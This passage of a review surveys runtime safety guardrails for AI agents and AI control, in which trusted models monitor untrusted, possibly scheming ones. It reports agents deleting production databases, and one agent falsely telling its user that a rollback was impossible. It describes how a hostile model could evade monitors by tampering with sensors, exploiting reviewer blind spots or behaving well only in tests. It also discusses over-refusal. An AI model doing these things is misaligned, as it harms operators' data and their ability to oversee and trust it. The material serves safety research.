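The second test used a simulated shopping site. The agent had to get the cart's total below $50, using only a text version of the web page. The cart held up to ten items, and the agent could remove at most five before checkout. Removing the wrong item did no immediate damage, but it used up one of the five removals.

In a hypothetical example, failure becomes unavoidable before checkout. The cart holds eight items, priced at $30, $25, $20, $18, $15, $14, $12 and $10, totaling $144. V is the budget minus the lowest total the agent can still reach.

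| Removed so far | Removals left | Lowest total still possible | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | $36 | +14 |
| $10 item | 4 | $41 | +9 |
| $10 and $12 items | 3 | $47 | +3 |
| $10, $12 and $14 items | 2 | $53 | −3 |

After the third poor choice the agent has two clicks left, but no way of using them will bring the total below $50.

ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without any special training. Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, also without special training, succeeded with five, four and five carts respectively. Eight carts are too few to tell these models apart with confidence, since a score of seven out of eight is consistent with a true success rate from about 47 to nearly 100 percent. GPT-4o's result suggests that an ordinary model may already be able to recover when a task is well covered on the web.

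The test is a weak argument for a learned guardrail, because a few lines of code could sort the items by price and compute V exactly. It also assumes that refusing is unsafe, since it sends the cart to checkout after a fixed number of clicks. In most real shops, the agent could leave the order unplaced without anyone losing money.

### Advising a driver

In the third test, the guardrail could influence the car only by talking to the driver, who was simulated by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something different. The correct steering action was already in ReGuard's prompt, so the experiment mainly tested how well ReGuard could word the advice.

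Training a model only for safety can make it produce gibberish, because the safety score doesn't reward readable sentences. Pandya and colleagues prevented this by restricting the model to words to which the original Llama assigned a high probability, and by blending the safety scores with the original Llama's scores.

| Share of runs that reached the goal | Ordinary driver | Driver who wants urgency |
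|---|---|---|
| No advice | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| ReGuard, only when its monitor objects | 64.2% | 41.6% |
| Untrained Llama 1B, at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |

ReGuard's advice helped, and its tone varied with the driver, with capital letters and warnings of danger for the second one. But ReGuard worked much better when it gave advice at every step than when its monitor determined when to give it, even though the monitor intervened in 62 percent of steps with the ordinary driver and 72 percent with the second. With the ordinary driver, the failure rate was 15.1 percent with advice at every step and 25.4 percent with the monitor. The two versions of ReGuard were trained separately, but the difference is consistent with a monitor that intervenes too rarely.

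### Agents that get stuck after a block

ReGuard has no formal guarantee, and Pandya and colleagues name two further limits. Training needs a simulator that reliably detects failures, and each guardrail enforces one fixed definition of failure. A guardrail trained to keep a cart under $50 would need retraining to exclude products the user is allergic to. For robots, Tabbara and colleagues have tried to remove the second limit with a filter that takes its rule as text, but its collision rates are still high. Pandya and colleagues published the conference version in July 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since.

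*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) supports their complaint about refusal. It tested agents built on two open models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on simulated airline and retail customer service. A verifier checked each action and gave a reason for each block, and the agent could try again. In one setting the verifier intercepted 94 percent of rule-breaking actions. But the share of episodes that succeeded after a block ranged from about 21 percent in airline tasks to nearly zero in retail. In the few episodes where an agent failed three times in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

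However, these agents were weak to begin with. They succeeded in only 21.3 percent of episodes with no rejection or technical error, compared with 18.7 percent of those with a rejection but no technical error, and most successful episodes included a rule violation. Stronger models may recover much better. But *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of coding agents, also found this problem. Guardrails caused the loss of useful work in 55 of 300 runs, and the paper identifies continuing safely after an intervention as the main remaining challenge.

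Several newer guardrails look ahead as ReGuard does but respond differently. *DreamGuard* (2026) estimates risk over many steps, then passes, holds or blocks the action. The system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) sends feedback to the agent, which revises its plan. *LEANGUARD* (2026) looks for a small edit that makes a blocked software call acceptable while preserving what the user wanted. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict an action's consequences and feeds the predicted risks into the agent's decision. It reports safety rates above 97.6 percent on its benchmarks.

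*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined designs like SafePred's with four agents. In office-style software tasks, letting the predictions block actions raised every agent's safety score by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but three of the four completed less of their work. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four agents completed more tasks safely. The guardrail used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Its forecasts were also less reliable further ahead, where a predictive guardrail is supposed to be most useful.

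Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions for one agent. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Inverting them completely gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that does very little has few opportunities to break a rule, as with the guardrail that could halt the simulation. ReGuard carries out its own replacement action, so it doesn't depend on the agent interpreting a warning correctly, but it depends just as much on accurate predictions.

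### Training the agent to fall back by itself

Another approach is to train the agent itself to recognise when to give up on a task and do something safer. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c in between for a safe fallback. In a maze where the agent could look for the goal or retreat to a safe square, it always retreated when trained with any tested c of 0.3 or more.

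An agent that succeeds less often than c earns more by retreating. As it retreats more, it has fewer successes to learn from, and eventually the training signal almost vanishes. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log p(success) + c log(1 − p(error)).

The first term falls towards minus infinity as success becomes rare, so the pressure to keep attempting the task never disappears. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where the fallback was to answer "I don't know", the most cautious version cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent while reducing success by only 3.1 percentage points. This could reduce how often a guardrail has to intervene, but it doesn't replace the guardrail, because the same model decides whether it is in trouble and nothing overrides it when it is wrong.

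### When stopping is good enough

The closest later work to ReGuard removes the need for a simulator. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, build their filter from ordinary logs of an agent at work. An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that describe the situation, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation. The logs show how each type of software call changes those facts. The method then computes the highest risk that any agent could create within a set number of calls:

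risk with k calls left = max over permitted calls of [ worst expected risk with k − 1 calls left ],

where "worst" covers every set of probabilities that the logs don't rule out. The software forbids calls until the risk from the starting point falls below a chosen limit. If the logs contain no example of a call in some situation, the method assumes that it could have any of its possible results, so the logs don't need to include accidents. ReGuard, by contrast, has to experience failures in order to learn from them.

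Baheri and Wei tested one filter with seven agents in a simulated file system, where some files contained hidden instructions to delete production logs and send them out. Without the filter, up to 84.7 percent of an agent's episodes ended in harm. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes did, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence. The filter also raised one three-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent of episodes. The model had been changing file permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, it went back for the confirmation.

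The guarantee holds only if the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei left out the fact about confirmation, their statistical test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could check. Passing the test doesn't prove that the chosen facts are complete.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can halt and hand over to a human from any state in which harm has not yet occurred, and that halting is always safe. This assumption, the opposite of ReGuard's premise, is reasonable for an agent tidying up files but false for a car without brakes. Many software tasks fall in between. If an agent has taken a shop's website offline to update its database, halting prevents further mistakes, but the site stays offline until somebody finishes or reverses the update.

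## Rule checks and rollback for agents that use software tools

Software agents are easier to monitor than robots in one way, because each tool call is text that a program can read before it runs. To pay somebody, for example, the agent writes a request with an amount and a recipient, and ordinary software carries it out. A monitor between the two can allow the call, block it, ask a person, or make a different call instead. It can also check the result afterwards and try to undo it. These monitors mostly apply rules that people can read, whereas ReGuard learned from simulated failures which actions to replace.

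### Rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. Suppose a user often asks an agent to send money to her son Bob, and wants to confirm payments to anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before every transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, the agent waits until the user approves or cancels the transfer. The rule could instead stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. Somebody still has to program the family check to distinguish a son named Bob from a new colleague named Bob.

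Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, up to 79 percent of the time, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Driving software obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. The rule checks took milliseconds.

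The third agent was told to write risky programs. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent, not counting two categories in which the agent never wrote the requested flaw. Wang and colleagues read the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show that AgentSpec can express and enforce a suitable rule, but not that anyone would think of the rule before an accident. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios.

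### Soteria: a plan approved in advance

An agent whose tool call has been blocked needs an alternative, and the customer-service agents in *The Verifier Tax* rarely found one by themselves. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) has the agent prepare an approved plan before it calls any tool. For example, an airline might allow a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and hasn't yet flown any of the flights.

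1. A language model translates the airline's written policy into formal rules, and engineers correct them. They also record what each tool requires and what it guarantees.
2. The agent writes a plan with branches: look up the booking, work out its age, cancel if it is under 24 hours old, and otherwise refuse.
3. A program verifier examines every path through the plan. It rejects this one because no step checks for flown flights. The agent receives the error and can try again, up to eight times.
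4. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules, because the agent may depart from its plan. If it tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call, and the plan shows which step should come next.

The plan plays a similar role to the stored sequence in Black-Box Simplex, but Simplex carries out its sequence automatically, while Soteria normally lets the agent choose another step. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan. If no version of the plan passes verification, the agent continues with the best partly verified one and relies on the monitor.

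The evaluation used 207 tasks and four models. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. The long computer tasks involved files, documents and command lines.

| Share of tasks | Airline | Retail | Long computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail, finished | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| No guardrail, finished without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| AgentSpec, finished without a violation | 56.0% | 37.7% | 9.3% |
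| Soteria, finished without a violation | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any task. That result is partly guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same formal rules that define a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. If they mistranslated a clause of the airline's policy, neither the monitor nor the score would show the error.

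The rise in completed tasks is stronger evidence. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans but no monitor finished 62 percent of tasks and committed 22 violations. Adding the monitor removed the violations, and the model still finished 62 percent, so blocking calls didn't lower the overall completion rate. The experiment didn't include a test of the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the approved alternative helped. On the long computer tasks, Opus finished fewer tasks with Soteria than with no guardrail, but most of the tasks it finished without a guardrail involved a violation.

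Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks. Soteria raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80, because the agent makes a new plan whenever the customer replies. On the long computer tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Two valid payments that break a budget

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $100,000. A rule allows a purchase if the amount already spent plus the new price is at most $100,000. Each agent wants to make a $60,000 purchase.

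| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads that $0 has been spent | Reads that $0 has been spent | $0 |
| 2 | $0 + $60,000 is within the budget, so the rule allows it | The same | $0 |
| 3 | Pays $60,000 | | $60,000 |
| 4 | | Pays $60,000 | $120,000 |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the agents overspent by $20,000. Sterling (2026) gives a similar example in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* and notes that database researchers call this failure write skew. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. The stopped robotaxis in San Francisco had a similar problem.

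A person's approval can also go out of date. If a manager approves a $60,000 payment at noon and another agent spends $60,000 at 12:30, carrying out the approved payment at one o'clock puts spending over budget. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this a stale approval.

One remedy is to check the total and make the payment as a single indivisible step. Agent A then gets its $60,000, and the software refuses agent B. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and one central program with access to the whole state accepts or rejects them. But if every action must wait its turn, unrelated work slows down. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, therefore coordinates only actions that depend on the same budget or stock. When human approval comes late, it either uses money it had already reserved or checks the budget again.

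The owner could also give each agent $50,000 of its own. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses this method of exclusive shares for agents that delegate work to one another. The method protects the budget even when the agents can't communicate. However, it causes false interventions, because neither agent can make a $60,000 purchase even if the other spends nothing.

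The code that enforces the shares can be wrong. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a helper's allowance from the budget of the agent that hires it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100,000 could give a helper minus $10,000 and end up with $110,000. Overspending is also a practical problem. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran a budget.

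### How often rules stop harmless work

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured false interventions by applying five general rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older model. The rules required approval before an agent deleted something, removed a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a setting. They fired on 70.1 percent of the runs in which an attacker had misled the agent and on 29.3 percent of harmless runs (36 of 123).

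At these rates, a company with ten successful attacks in 10,000 runs would catch seven of them and stop about 2,900 harmless runs. In the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also on 79.2 percent of harmless runs, because paying bills is a normal part of a banking agent's work.

The rate would probably be lower in a system that asks for approval. In these recordings the user gives one instruction and has no chance to approve anything later, so a rule against unapproved payments applied to every payment. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations from another benchmark, in which agents are supposed to ask first. In 52.5 percent of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

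Limiting the payment rule to recipients who had never appeared in the account's records also reduced the number of harmless banking runs it stopped, from 11 of 25 to 6. Its detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. An attacker could defeat the narrower rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which worked in 94 percent of the runs the rule had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by trusting a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines then worked, and the rule stopped no additional harmless runs.

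Checks for outdated information can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to publish a copy of some data. The agent reads that the copy has passed validation and is at version 17, but another program changes the record to version 18 before the agent publishes. Publishing is still safe if the change only adds an audit note, but not if it records that validation failed.

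One experiment compared three checks on sixteen operations in a real database, with scripted changes made just before the agent's action took effect. The first check blocked the action if anything in the database had changed, the second if the record's version had changed, and the third only if a stated safety condition no longer held.

| Check | Harmless changes that led to a block | Undeclared hazards caught |
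|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| Record's version changed | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0 of 5 |

All three checks prevented every unsafe action that the stated conditions covered. The last column shows the results for five hazards that the conditions left out, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five, while the cruder checks caught three because the record had changed. A precise rule avoids false interventions only by depending on its author to have anticipated every hazard. When an agent is about to delete customer data, a needless block does little harm, so a change to the record may be reason enough to stop, even if the check can't identify what changed.

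The version check also depends on where the version number comes from. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the agent wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of actions were unsafe. This happened because some models wrote the wrong number and it happened to match the new version. When the monitor stored the number itself, no actions were unsafe. This is a small example of the fifth condition, since the controller could disable the check by accident.

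The explanation an agent receives after a block also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Small open models did so 48.2 percent of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6 percent when they were told which condition had failed and were shown the current value.

### What a fallback is in software

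In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the database behind entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live service during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. Operators should therefore get information about backups from the system that stores them, not from the agent that caused the damage.

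In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The agent deleted the database and its attached backups with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) explains that Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume deleted both. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

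The agent had used an access token meant for managing web domains. PocketOS had created the token without knowing that it could also delete data. The agent sent the request with a general-purpose command, so a rule attached to a tool called "delete database" would not have fired. Either a monitor has to cover every route to an action, or the access token has to lack permission for it.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway eventually recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

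In Simplex terms, a database is in a recoverable state only while a usable copy exists that the agent's next call can't destroy. A monitor can check for a recent backup in separate storage before it allows a deletion. Restoring a backup is one of several possible fallbacks, and each leaves some damage unrepaired.

| Fallback | What it can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Prevents further calls | Damage already done and half-finished work |
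| Restoring a backup | Returns the operator's own data to an earlier state | The loss of everything recorded since then |
| Compensating | Offsets an effect with a new action, such as a refund | Fees, delays and anything the other party won't reverse |

Suppose a car-rental firm takes 40 reservations an hour and an agent corrupts its database 45 minutes after the last backup. Pausing the agent leaves the database corrupted. Restoring the backup repairs it but loses the 30 reservations made since then, and those customers still have confirmation emails and will come for their cars. The firm then has to compensate by finding the emails and re-entering the bookings, or by apologizing and paying for taxis.

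Some actions have no adequate fallback. An agent can follow a mistaken message with a correction, but the recipient will still have read the original. If an agent leaks a password, the password's owner can replace it to prevent further use, but can't retrieve customer records that somebody has already copied. A bank may try to recall a payment, but a thief will probably have moved the money. Retrying a request can also do damage. As Zheng and colleagues note, a request can succeed even if its confirmation never arrives, so an agent that tries again may pay twice.

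For these actions, protection has to come beforehand, and the simplest form is often a delay. If the software holds outgoing emails for ten minutes and payments to new recipients for a day, they can be cancelled easily and reliably during that time. The delay helps only if a person or program notices the mistake before it ends, and it also slows legitimate emails and payments.

Attempts to apply Simplex directly to language-model agents are at an early stage. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) proposes a Simplex-style interceptor that can terminate an agent, but tests it only by simulating it on recorded failures from four tasks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates advice that language models give to operators of chemical plants. Its framework accepts holding, verifying or asking for help as a correct answer when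 the evidence is poor, but the paper states that the framework doesn't inherit Simplex's guarantees.

### Whether one layer of checks is enough

In May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argued in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of enforcement can make a language-model agent safe, because the information needed for safety checks becomes available at different times. Before the agent observes anything, a check can establish whether its plan matches the user's request and the rules. A check can establish whether conditions are suitable only after the agent observes its surroundings, and whether each movement is safe only while the agent is moving.

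Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot that must visit three rooms and bring water to residents who need it. The first layer rejects a plan that ignores rest periods. The second blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movements. They also cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60 percent for safety, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove their case.

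The probability that an execution is safe in all three respects is

P(safe) = P(plan acceptable) × P(conditions suitable, given that) × P(movements safe, given both).

If each factor is 0.99, the product is about 0.97, so about 30 in every 1,000 executions could be unsafe. The layers guard against different harms, and one layer can't make up for another's failure. For example, even a perfect check on movement would not stop a plan that sends the robot into the wrong room.

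The point about timing is convincing, and the database experiments support it. When Zheng and colleagues checked the safety condition and then wrote to the database in a separate step, a dangerous change made between the check and the write got past the check every time. Putting the same condition inside the write prevented this. Soteria's results also support the point, since verified plans alone still led to violations and checking each call removed them.

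But it doesn't follow that an agent needs exactly three layers, since one monitor with access to all the information could run before, during and after planning. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a monitor would recreate the three stages inside one component, so their claim depends partly on what counts as a layer. Software agents don't move physically, so their closest equivalent to the third layer is a check at the moment a call takes effect.

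Three layers can also miss a failure that involves several agents. If each purchasing agent had its own three layers, both $60,000 payments could pass all of them, because each agent's plan, view of the budget and payment would look acceptable. Bensalem and colleagues list systems with several agents as an open problem. But one well-placed safeguard can be enough to prevent a particular harm. If Railway had delayed the deletion of PocketOS's data and backups, the company could have cancelled it whatever the agent had intended, though the same delay would not have protected against a leaked password.

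## Trusted models that oversee untrusted ones

A simple rule can delay every deletion, but it can't detect a deliberate flaw in 400 lines of new code. Finding one requires reading the code, and AI agents write far more code than people can read, so a developer can have another language model read it.

The field of AI control designs this kind of oversight to work even if the model under review is scheming, or secretly working against the people who run it. Typically, a strong untrusted model does the work, and a weaker trusted model scores how suspicious each proposed action looks. Actions with low scores go ahead. For the others, the software can block the action, carry out the trusted model's own version instead, or ask a person. The reviewer is weaker on purpose, because it is easier to believe that a model isn't scheming if it can't plan a deception and keep it up, but a weaker model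 also misses more.

The threshold for sending an action to a person depends on how many actions people have time to review. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the staff can review 20, the system can send them only the most suspicious 2 percent.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations. It warns that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight. Its companion report on agents includes runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing risk, so developers may well use both AI overseers and runtime assurance on the same agents.

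### Five differences from runtime assurance

In both AI control and Simplex, a simpler component can overrule a more capable one that nobody has shown to be safe. They differ in what makes the simpler component trustworthy and in what it can do.

| | Runtime assurance | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | A proof about the fallback and the system's behaviour | Evidence that the trusted model isn't scheming |
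| Definition of harm | A set of states, fixed in advance | The reviewer's judgement of each action |
| Fallback | A verified manoeuvre or plan | Blocking, the trusted model's version, or a person |
| Time to decide | Often less than a second | Often minutes or hours |
| Guarantee | No failure while the assumptions hold | An estimated rate of missed harm |

Nobody can currently prove that a language model isn't scheming, and tests provide limited evidence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a deceptive system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well only when it sees them. A weak model is less likely to manage this, which is a reason to trust it as a reviewer. That reason becomes weaker if developers use stronger reviewers to keep up with the models under review.

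Defining harm is a problem for both approaches. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) distinguishes the true failure set, meaning all the states that count as failures, from the one an AI system infers. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not notice that it has hurt a user. A safety filter can keep the system out of only the inferred set, so its guarantee doesn't cover harms the system fails to recognise.

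A language model can recognise some hazards that no engineer has listed. Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot helps a user make popcorn while the user's parents are out, and recommends microwaving the kernels in a bowl covered with a plate. GPT-4 warned that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that trapped steam could blow the cover off. Bajcsy and Fisac call such examples anecdotal, but AI control depends on a model's ability to recognise unlisted hazards.

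### Hostile controllers

Runtime assurance can protect against malice as well as accidents, although people often distinguish it from AI control by saying that it covers only accidents while AI control covers malice. The safety theorem that Mehmood and colleagues proved for Black-Box Simplex holds for every output of the controllers, including outputs chosen to cause a crash. Bajcsy and Fisac proved a similar theorem for AI systems that interact with people. It covers any method the AI might use to choose its actions, and any human behaviour within stated limits.

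These theorems cover hostile controllers because the monitor calculates only the physical effects of commands, not the motives behind them. Suppose the rover from the first example is travelling at 4 m/s and needs 4 metres to stop. Five metres from a wall, a hostile controller orders it to keep its speed for another half second. That would leave it 3 metres from the wall, with too little room to stop, so the monitor rejects the command, just as it would if a bug had produced it. The hostile controller can still make the rover useless by forcing one override after another. It can also do any damage that the failure set doesn't include, such as driving over a flower bed.

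A proof that covers every command holds even when the controller is hostile. A filter with only a good average record doesn't offer the same protection, because its error rate was measured on ordinary commands and may not hold for malicious ones. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, one monitor met its overall target but missed far more of the dangers caused by the block, and a hostile controller could concentrate on those.

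The Simplex guarantee fails if the controller can influence the sensors, the monitor or the switch. For example, a robot arm can block its own camera with an object, and a program can crash a computer it shares with the monitor. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the controllers on dedicated hardware and using a default plan if a controller does not respond. Bajcsy and Fisac say that unauthorised parties must not be able to remove or alter the filter.

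Their own filter has a weakness here, however, because it reads the internal state of the AI model it guards. The theorem allows any method of choosing actions from that state, but it guarantees only that the state will never be one the system counts as a failure. If the model represents a dangerous conversation as harmless, the filter will treat it as harmless too. The collision filter that relied on a robot policy's own attention had the same weakness. A separate model could supply the filter's description of the situation, but it might represent the conversation less accurately.

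The guarantee also fails when the observed state doesn't reveal the harm. Suppose two programs pass the same tests, but one contains a flaw that an intruder will exploit next year. If the monitor records only the test results, both programs have the same state and the same value of V, so no threshold can separate them, and telling them apart requires examining the code.

A software agent that maintains a company's servers can present both problems. It may be able to change the monitor's settings, and it may write code with a flaw that no test reveals. An agent that spends money from a bank account presents neither problem if the bank's own computers enforce a limit of $10,000 a day, because it can't spend more than that from the account, whatever its motives. So whether a Simplex-style guarantee applies depends on what the monitor can measure and what the controller can access, not on whether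 the controller is hostile or whether it runs a robot or a server.

### A hundred harmful actions

Suppose a reviewer misses 1 percent of harmful actions, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of n harmful actions gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Harmful actions attempted | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
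| 300 | 95% |

Under a valid safe-set guarantee, every step that starts in the safe set also ends there, so the hundredth hostile command is no more likely to cause a failure than the first.

But the guarantee is valid only if the model of the world is accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent and n at 100, that minimum is 37 percent, so the chance of failure could be up to 63 percent, the same figure as for the reviewer. The fighter jet largely avoids this problem because engineers can limit the size of the model's errors and add a margin to cover them, so an error smaller than the margin doesn't cause a crash on any flight. Nobody knows how to put a similar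 limit on a reviewer's errors of judgement.

The table assumes that nothing happens when the reviewer catches a harmful action, which makes AI control look less effective than it could be. If the operators shut the agent down after the first catch, the agent can do harm only if its first attempt gets through. The chance of that is 1 percent, however many attempts it had planned.

False alarms make it hard to respond so firmly. If the reviewer also flags 1 percent of harmless actions, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will cause about ten false alarms daily. The operators can't shut it down every time, so they have to investigate each alarm, and they may wrongly dismiss a real one. A hostile model might also wait for a case that the reviewer handles badly, which would raise its chance of success above 1 percent.

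### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding another reviewer should help. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation, in which two redundant components that fail independently, each at most once in n cases, fail together at most once in n² cases. Two independent reviewers that each miss 1 percent of harmful actions would then both miss only one in 10,000. Their examples of redundancy include a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar, and a group of AI models that look for malicious inputs.

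Independent errors are more plausible for the car's sensors, because they use different physical signals. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share blind spots, such as an unusual programming language or a plausible but false comment in the code. The next table shows how much shared blind spots matter when each reviewer misses 1 percent of harmful actions.

| Share of one reviewer's misses that the other also misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Chance that at least one of 100 gets through |
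|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100% | 1% | 63% |

If the second reviewer also misses half of the harmful actions that the first one misses, adding it reduces the risk from 63 to 39 percent. If their misses were independent, the risk would fall to 1 percent. Developers can estimate the overlap by planting harmful actions and counting how many get past both reviewers. The estimate will be too low if real sabotage is harder to recognise than the planted examples.

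The trusted model can also make the same errors as the untrusted one, a problem that robot guardrails can have too with the models they check. A check that uses different information therefore usually helps more than another model reading the same text. For example, one program could run the code in isolation while another records which computers the code tries to contact.

The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes defence in depth, a strategy in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the International AI Safety Report illustrates this with the Swiss cheese picture that Google DeepMind also uses for robots. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 edition finds that safeguards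 reduce failure rates but are still insufficient for many high-stakes uses. It also notes that human oversight gets harder as AI systems become more autonomous.

### What software makes easier

Software has advantages that partly make up for the weaker guarantee. Operators can often pause a software agent for hours before an important action, whereas a jet can't stop in mid-air while engineers discuss its next manoeuvre. Operators can also try the action on a copy of the files the agent is working on and look at the result.

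Suppose an agent proposes to reorganise a database with 80,000 customer records. The staff test the change on a copy and find that it deletes the addresses from 300 records. They reject the change, and the real database is unaffected. The copy is an almost perfect world model for this task. The robot filter that chose among 16 possible plans needed an exact simulator, which doesn't exist for any home, but a company can often make an exact copy of its own data.

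Operators can also restart an agent from a saved point and see whether it makes the same choice. If the software holds deletions for 48 hours, other reviewers can reread the agent's log in that time and catch something the first reviewer missed. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities for AI agents include sandboxing, which means confining agents to controlled environments to contain their mistakes.

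However, a copy of the company's data doesn't include its customers, its bank or other companies' computers, and actions that affect them may be irreversible. The test result, like an approval, can also go out of date while the agent waits. A scheming model that recognised the copy as a test could behave well until it reached the real system. Still, waiting is harmless in many office tasks, so ReGuard's premise that refusing to act can be dangerous applies less often there. Although the harm software agents might do is harder to define, they often have an easier fallback than humanoids do.

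### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the kind of guarantee used in engineering to powerful AI. In their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, an AI system's output takes effect only after a check that uses three components.

1. A world model describes mathematically how the output would affect the world, including what is uncertain.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
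3. A verifier produces a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

As with Simplex, the check doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system or know whether it is hostile. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring whether the world model still matches reality, and disabling the AI if it doesn't. They acknowledge that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the proposal also needs a trustworthy backup system to bring the car to a safe state.

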